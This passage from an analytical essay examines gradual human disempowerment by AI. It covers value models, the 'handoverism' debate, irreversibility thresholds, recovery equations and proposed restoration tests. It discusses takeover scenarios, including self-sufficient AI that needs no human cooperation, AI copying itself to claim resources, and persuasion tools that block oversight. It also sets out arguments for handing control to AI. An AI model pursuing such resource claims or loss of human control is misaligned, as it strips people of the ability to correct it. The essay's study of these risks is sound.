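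Logarithmic values are in between. Every tenfold increase in the total adds one point, and every tenfold fall in the share removes one. A drop in the share from 100% to 1% therefore removes two points, however large the total is, but 1,000-fold growth in the total adds three.

Linear values are unusual in everyday life, where a second house matters less than the first. They make more sense for someone who wants there to be as many flourishing lives as possible. In Bales's example, humans keep the Earth and AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. This might be no loss to someone who wants a good life for their family and a thriving Earth, but a person who wants the galaxy full of happy people would lose nearly everything.

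A peaceful division could be attractive if people are satisfied with little and AI systems want as much as possible. If people were left with 1% of everything, the AI systems would give up only that 1%, and people would get about 91% of the value they could get from having everything. People with linear values would do badly, because 1% of everything would give them only 1% of that value.

But people who are soon satisfied have a stronger reason to worry about safety. Suppose accepting the 1% share brings a risk of losing everything. A person with linear values would still accept it if the risk was below 90%, while a person with the soon-satisfied values in the table would refuse if the risk was above 45%. The share can therefore matter to both, to the first because they want the resources themselves and to the second because they want to protect what they already have.

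Even people with linear values lose in proportion to their share only if they see no value in what AI does with the rest. Let *q* be the value to them of a unit of resources that AI directs, compared with a unit that people direct. The fraction of the possible value that they get is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

If *s* is 1% and *q* is 0, they get 1% of it. If *q* is one half, they get 50.5%.

### AI systems as successors

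Even without AI, people not yet born will hold nearly all wealth and public offices a century from now, and their values may shock people alive today. Few people call this loss of control a catastrophe. Hanson regards advanced AI as a kind of descendant and thinks people should judge it by similar standards.

The comparison with human generations shows that a group can lose its share of control without anything having gone wrong. But children learn many of their values from the people they replace, and usually take over as their parents retire or die, whereas AI systems could displace people in the middle of their lives. Past generations might also have regarded the change in values as a loss, and the fact that they couldn't prevent it doesn't make it good.

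Some utilitarians who replied to *Gradual Disempowerment* start from the interests of AI systems instead. They argue that sentience is what matters morally, whether a mind is made of neurons or silicon. If AI systems have experiences and preferences, resources that serve them are not wasted, and *q* could be close to 1.

Both sides of this argument cite the decline of the aristocracy. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he knew, English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while their society became much richer. He treats this as a warning, but it is encouraging to a utilitarian because most people were not aristocrats and the new wealth improved many of their lives.

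But the people who gained from industry were certainly sentient, and nobody knows whether AI systems are. Suppose a unit of resources directed by AI is worth as much as one directed by people if AI systems are sentient, and worth nothing if they aren't. If there is a 20% chance that they are sentient, the expected value of *q* is 0.2, and a fall in the human share to 1% loses about 79% of the expected value.

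AI systems can also copy themselves. If each copy had the same claim to resources as a person, a system could gain a larger claim than all of humanity by making ten billion copies of itself. If the interests of AI systems matter, that is a reason to leave them some resources, but it doesn't settle how much they should get or who should decide.

### Choosing to hand over control

In November 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether people should give up control voluntarily. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes "handoverism" as the view that humanity survives but entrusts its future direction to AI. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preference, but was much better than everyone dying.

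According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if this harms human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that giving control to aligned AI systems may serve those interests best. Teslo understands Alexander to favour a version in which people build a godlike AI, become convinced it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

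It is hard to tell how many people want this. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites the same estimate as the share who support handover, but the views Teslo describes include those of people who are merely resigned to it.

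Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a similar distinction in a lecture that he later adapted as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He said that people in the industry agree on a future in which AI sidelines humans because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Believing that people will lose their share of control is not evidence that losing it would be acceptable.

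The positive case is that AI could make better decisions than people. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes people who argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to driving, which they think people should mostly give up once statistics show that driverless cars are safer.

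The comparison leaves out whether people can take back control. A passenger in a driverless car makes none of the driving decisions but still chooses the destination and can get out. The passenger has lost nearly all control if we count decisions, but the car passes both the reasons test and the take-back test. An AI government that nobody could dismiss might pass the reasons test but would fail the take-back test.

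Mills associates the case for handing control to AI with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but notes that he has also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei denied believing people should "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion absurd. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination.

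Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements, and doubts the denial. Whatever Amodei believes, giving AI tasks is hard to separate from letting it govern. An AI system that drafts the budget, forecasts its effects and answers ministers' questions about it may in effect decide the budget, even if it was only assigned those three tasks.

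Opponents of a handover to AI also object that nobody has asked most of humanity about it. Teslo finds it hard to see what part their consent would play, or what democracy would mean afterwards. Williams describes a handover as extremely unpopular with the public. According to Mills, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people "should not be okay" with a handover of society.

Some losses have little to do with resources or consent. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) sets Alexander's proposal beside smaller examples. In one, a speaker presented slides that Claude had obviously written. In another, a friend who had never attempted a software-assisted speedrun of a Pokémon game set a world record for one after a couple of days of prompting Claude. A larger total doesn't compensate people who value doing things themselves, because their loss is in not having done them.

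In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with critics that handover is not a good solution, but argues that every proposed alternative is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, people can have all of a smaller total or little control over a larger one, but they cannot keep 100% of the 1,000-fold total, so the 990 units they seemed to lose were never available.

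### Keeping the choice open

Wiblin asked Duvenaud whether gradual disempowerment was bad for people or for the future as a whole. Duvenaud replied that the two concerns were basically the same. If people stay in control and conclude that the best future belongs to other beings, they can still create that future. If they lose control through competition, he expects a result nobody would endorse, such as beings that pursue growth for its own sake.

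The best support for this reply is that people who have control can give it up later, while people who have given it up may be unable to get it back. Suppose a handover has a 70% chance of turning out well, with a value of 100, and a 30% chance of turning out badly, with a value of 0. Keeping control for good is worth 60. If people could find out which it would be by waiting, at a cost of 10, their options would be:

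| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never hand over | 60 |
| Hand over now | 70 |
| Wait, then hand over only if it would turn out well | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 |

Waiting is the best option here, although handing over immediately is better than never handing over. Waiting is no longer best if the loss from waiting exceeds 18 or if people learn nothing in the meantime.

Wiblin objected that some things might be valuable whether or not anyone believes they are. Machines might then create a good future that no human would have chosen. Duvenaud thinks that what is good depends on what is in people's heads, and he called a future that fulfilled people's desires after their deaths a "weird corner case". That answers a different objection, because if value doesn't depend on human desires, a future could be good without fulfilling any of them.

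Wiblin also suggested that satisfying the preferences of conscious AI systems might be good in itself, which would make handing over resources less worrying. Under Duvenaud's reply, people would decide how much those preferences count, and they would have a stake in the answer. Aristocrats asked to decide whether industrialists and workers should gain power might likewise have refused, sincerely believing that they were protecting civilisation.

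The reply also doesn't explain how people would keep the choice open. Duvenaud expects competition to prevent elected governments from slowing automation, even when voters ask them to. If he is right, people might decide to wait and still lose control.

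## Where a decline could become irreversible

Waiting to decide whether to hand over control to AI makes sense only while people could still refuse. They would therefore want to know the irreversibility threshold, the level below which they could no longer raise their share of control. Nobody has measured this threshold for any society, and it is easy to confuse with two other kinds of threshold.

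### Three kinds of threshold

A harm threshold is a level at which people are already badly off, whatever happens next. If people need 10% of a country's farmland to feed themselves, then 10% is a harm threshold for their share.

A decision threshold is a level at which a rule changes who can decide. Take an assembly of 100 seats that passes ordinary laws by simple majority and changes the constitution by a two-thirds vote. If people drop from 51 seats to 50, they can no longer pass laws alone. This is why a bloc's voting power changes so much around one half. If they drop from 34 seats to 33, they can no longer block changes to the constitution, including the removal of any seats it reserves for them.

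The irreversibility threshold can be far below both of these decision thresholds. A political party can drop from 55 seats to 30 and win a majority again a few years later, because voters still choose who fills the seats. The irreversibility threshold can also be far above both. Suppose people hold 80 seats, but AI systems collect the taxes and make all the payments, and no person knows how to do either. The assembly can vote to replace those systems but has no way to carry out its decision.

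Whether a loss of control is permanent also need not depend on how much it harms people. If AI systems mismanaged the food supply for a month, people might go hungry and then quickly regain control. In Bales's example, by contrast, people flourish on Earth but may never get back the rest of the Milky Way.

### What would make a loss permanent

Boudreaux sees three obstacles to leaving the RAND end state: the need for consent from those in power, lost skills, and cost. These obstacles also apply to less extreme cases.

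People have always had some way to put pressure on those in power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even history's most abhorrent systems relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficient AI systems, which could run and expand their own mines, factories and power plants even if a plague killed everyone. Such systems would not face this pressure. Self-sufficiency does not correspond to any particular share of control. AI systems that directed 90% of an economy would still have a reason to bargain with people if they needed them to repair the power lines. If the systems needed nobody, they could refuse to bargain even while directing only 10%.

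Skills fade without practice, and people may stop learning them even before AI does the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in any skill that AI seems likely to take over. If students avoid translation because they expect AI to do it in ten years, there will be few young translators even while people still do all the translating.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced doctors who used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they worked without it again, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, was 21% lower. This shows how quickly a skill can decline but not whether it comes back.

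Cost could make a loss permanent even if recovery remained physically possible. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding human expertise would be so expensive for so long that institutions would have good reason not to try. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how much an institution has delegated, and which of its layers have lost their abilities. A tax office that has lost its junior staff can ask its senior staff to train new ones. If the senior staff have retired too, the office has to rebuild its expertise from nothing, while an AI system already does the work more cheaply.

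### A model of recovery and collapse

A simple equation shows how such a threshold could work. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let *h* be the human share of control and *c* the irreversibility threshold, and suppose that each year *h* changes at the rate

*h*(1 − *h*)(*h* − *c*)

The last factor is positive when the share is above *c* and negative when it is below, so the share rises towards 1 in the first case and falls towards 0 in the second. If *c* is 0.4, a share of 0.5 initially rises by 2.5 percentage points a year, and a share of 0.3 falls by 2.1 points. The share changes slowly at first when it is close to the threshold. Two countries with shares of 0.41 and 0.39 would each move by only about a quarter of a point in the first year, although the first country's share would eventually approach 1 and the second's would approach 0.

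The threshold may move. Suppose *c* starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.02 a year as skills decay, while people keep handing over new tasks just fast enough to hold their share at 0.6. The table shows what would happen if they stopped handing over tasks in a given year and *c* then stayed constant.

| Year | Threshold *c* | Share | Initial change if people stop delegating | Time to reach a share of 0.9 |
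|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.6 | +7.2 points a year | 4 years |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.6 | +2.4 points a year | 7.5 years |
| 14 | 0.58 | 0.6 | +0.5 points a year | 14 years |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.6 | None | Never |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.6 | −2.4 points a year | Never |

Recovery would get slower until year 15 and then become impossible without some additional effort. The share would be 0.6 every year, so anyone who tracked only the share would conclude that the situation was stable.

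More detailed models of individual skill produce the same effect. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who repeatedly faces similar tasks and can do each one alone or give it to an AI. Practice builds the person's skill, which erodes when they delegate. They delegate more whenever the AI performs better than they do. Depending on where they start, they end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or without the skill and delegating everything.

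Better AI moves the boundary between becoming fully skilled and losing the skill. Take a person whose skill is 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the best possible, and who delegates 20% of tasks. With Huang and Vishnoi's default settings, which include an AI skill of 0.5, the boundary for this person is at 33% delegation, so they end up fully skilled. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the boundary is at 11% or lower, and the same person, still delegating 20% of tasks, eventually loses the skill.

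Park and colleagues apply a similar model to whole societies. In their model, learning builds on existing skill, so someone starting from nothing learns about 25 times more slowly than someone with half the maximum skill. Skill in the model collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert human performance. They score AI performance by averaging results on four tests such as the bar exam, and by that measure GPT-4 had passed the 85% level by March 2023.

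Evidence for this figure is thin. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single measurement, so the model was bound to fit. In a larger test, the model closely fitted mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But that test used data on internet use in place of delegation to AI, so it cannot show where AI causes a collapse. Exam results are also weak evidence of how well AI does a whole job.

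### Evidence needed to estimate the threshold

To estimate *c*, researchers would need to observe groups that had lost different amounts of control and then tried to regain it. If groups with a share above 0.4 usually succeeded and those below usually failed, *c* would be around 0.4.

Huang and Vishnoi describe a practical way to calculate the boundary for individual skills. Researchers would record how many tasks people delegate, test them on random tasks without AI, and score the AI on similar tasks. They would repeat these measurements over time to estimate how fast skills decay and how quickly people change their habits, then use the estimates to calculate the boundary. They could check the result by testing whether people who started on opposite sides of the boundary grew further apart.

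Organisations could supply similar data by giving up AI for a few months in some departments. These data would probably make recovery look easier than it would be for a whole society, because a hospital that has lost a skill can hire people who still have it, while humanity as a whole can't.

### Definitions of the point of no return

Some researchers define irreversibility by what people can still do instead of by their share of control. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly.

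A decline can become irreversible before any loss of control is visible. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a developer keeps a superhuman AI isolated, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon build and release their own. In another, ordinary AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition prevents any slowdown. In a third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so partisan that governments will not take the risk seriously. In the first example, people might still direct nearly all wealth and decisions, so their share of control would be close to 1 even after the point of no return.

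The date of the point of no return depends on who is acting and what tools they have. A government that can close data centres would reach its point later than a charity that can only publish reports. Kokotajlo also accepts that people might lose influence over several years and may already be losing it.

*AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" version of the point of no return, in which people could in theory still turn AI off but governments lack the will. One objection is that political will comes and goes, so governments could regain it later. This objection is reasonable if people form their opinions freely, but much weaker if AI systems influence what voters want.

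Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard for permanence, under which people must have lost meaningful influence and also have no realistic way to restore it. Their variable for human agency, which runs from 0 to 1, has no level at which a loss becomes permanent, so the paper uses a separate number for the probability that people will avoid permanent loss. A society that had handed most decisions to AI for a trial period, but kept trained staff ready to take over, might score 0.2 for agency and 0.9 for that probability. One that still made most decisions but was closing its last training colleges might score 0.8 for agency and 0.3 for the probability.

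Under this standard, failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent, since a society that has not regained control after 50 years might still do so later. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why society can no longer recover. This requirement guards against giving up too early, but such an explanation may be possible only after it is too late to act.

Forecasters need questions whose answers can eventually be checked. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The study's definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

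One reader objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophe the reader expected from an AI takeover. In the scenarios the reader thought likely, the economy grows enormously and some people survive, but AI systems control almost everything. The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia. The reader suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. That test is closer to the idea of disempowerment, but forecasters would find it harder to verify than a population figure.

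For McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, experts proposed questions whose answers would be most informative about AI risk. One of the most informative was about "administrative disempowerment". According to Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, a version of this question on a forecasting site, any one of these events in a single country would count:

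| What AI systems do | Minimum scale | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| Block access to financial assets | 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP | One year |
| Prevent people from voting in a liberal democracy | 5% of voting-age citizens | One national election |
| Restrict travel | More than 3% of residents | Three months |
| Restrict lawful use of the internet | More than 10% of the population | Three months |
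| Legally restrict access to housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens | One year |

A commenter on the site thought these criteria were far from what most people mean by the term, such as an AI taking over a national government. The criteria can be wrong in both directions. Faulty fraud-detection software might meet them by freezing 1% of a country's bank accounts for a year, even if officials could switch it off at any time. AI systems could write every law and run every company without meeting them, as long as nobody's travel or vote was restricted. The question can help predict a later catastrophe, but a "yes" would not show that people had irreversibly lost control.

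### Early-warning signals and false alarms

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues have studied signs that a system is approaching a tipping point. One sign is that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. For example, a clear lake that is close to turning murky may take longer to clear after each storm.

The recovery model behaves the same way. When people direct nearly everything, they need ln 2 ÷ (1 − *c*) years to reverse half of a small loss. This is 1 year if *c* is 0.3, 1.7 years if *c* is 0.6 and 6.9 years if *c* is 0.9. Researchers could therefore look for a rising threshold without knowing its level. If a city let AI systems direct all its ambulances during emergencies, researchers could time how long human dispatchers took to resume the work after each emergency. In statistics such as the human share of spending, slower recovery would tend to produce larger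 swings and make each reading more like the one before.

But dispatchers might take longer only because the AI was doing well and nobody was in a hurry. A change in measurement method can also look like a real change, as may have happened with Cloudflare's figures for bot traffic.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose five of 100 industries are close to an irreversibility threshold, and a test detects four of them but also flags 20% of the other 95. Of its 23 alarms, 19 would be false. The test would be good enough for deciding which industries to inspect, but not for banning AI from all 23.

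The method can also miss real dangers. If *c* stayed at 0.4 and a cyberattack cut the human share from 0.9 to 0.3 in a week, there would be no earlier slowdown to detect. These data would also give no warning of Kokotajlo's isolated AI. Official statistics may also be too infrequent, since quarterly figures provide only 80 readings in 20 years.

### The case against a sharp threshold

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. People have often resisted new technologies or changed how they used them, so Jedlička expects the path of any decline to branch, reverse or jump.

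Expectations alone can change events. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose control to AI might organise against it well before they lose much. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of social break, caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat such resistance. Jedlička's historical examples show that resistance can change how people use a technology, but not that it would be strong enough in this case.

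Suppose that, in the recovery model, people respond to losing control by taking back an additional *s*(1 − *h*) each year, so they push harder as their share, *h*, falls. If *s* is greater than *c*²/4, the share rises from every level and there is no irreversibility threshold. When *c* is 0.4, *s* must be above 0.04. At 0.04, this extra effort restores about two percentage points a year when the share is one half.

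Now suppose that people also need some of their remaining control to resist, so that the additional amount is *s* × *h*(1 − *h*). The threshold then moves down from *c* to *c* − *s* but doesn't disappear. The risk of an irreversible decline therefore depends largely on whether people who have lost most of their control can still fight back. Strikes and protests lose force as machines replace workers and soldiers, which supports the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. But resistance that starts early, as Jedlička expects, would avoid this problem.

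Loss of control can also be a matter of degree. In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) analyse its "degrees and dynamics" to help governments prepare. If there is no sharp threshold, each further loss might be somewhat harder to reverse than the last.

### Minimum human participation and restoration tests

Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation that would vary by area, such as democratic government or critical infrastructure, depending on what each needs to stay legitimate and reversible.

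If there is a sharp threshold but nobody knows where it is, the minimum human share of control needs a safety margin. Suppose the threshold, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. A minimum of 0.5 leaves a 25% chance that a share at the minimum is below the threshold, while a minimum of 0.6 leaves none. If *c* rose, the minimum would have to rise too. If there is no sharp threshold, governments can weigh the downsides of keeping people involved now against those of bringing them back later, and correct mistakes as they go.

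A fixed amount of practice could help in either case. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the two opposite outcomes arise because people change what share of tasks they delegate. If a rule fixes that share, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. With the default settings, that level is 67% of the maximum if people delegate 20% of tasks, but only 11% if they delegate 80%. A small amount of compulsory practice can therefore remove the threshold but still leave people with little skill.

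Park and colleagues are more optimistic about small amounts of work without AI. In their simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than having no rule. The 92% is relative to the skill preserved without the rule, not the share of original skill that remained. Neither model has enough evidence behind it to show that 20% would be sufficient.

The restoration tests that Moon and Boudreaux recommend could cover each reason a loss might be permanent. For example, a tax office might switch off its AI systems for a week without warning. Managers would learn whether they could switch them off without the supplier's permission, how many tax returns the staff could process correctly, and how much it would cost to work without the systems for a year. If the staff correctly processed 300 returns in one year's test, 200 in the next year's and 120 the year after,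 recovery would be getting harder even if the official human share had stayed the same.

The interruptions might themselves preserve skills. In Park and colleagues' model, periodic AI failures leave people with 2.7 times as much capability.

Tests can also give false reassurance. Sahoo warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which formal opportunities to object make an institution look accountable and so help it delegate more. A tax office could run its test in the quietest week of the year, then use the result to justify further delegation. One safeguard would be to decide before the test what happens if the office fails, such as a ban on further delegation until it passes.

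A successful test in one office also does not show that the whole country could manage without AI, because the office can still rely on AI-run banks, power grids and phone networks. Switching off the AI in all these systems at once would be a much better test, but it could kill people if hospitals depended on them. Such a test is therefore safest early, while people can still do most of the work themselves.
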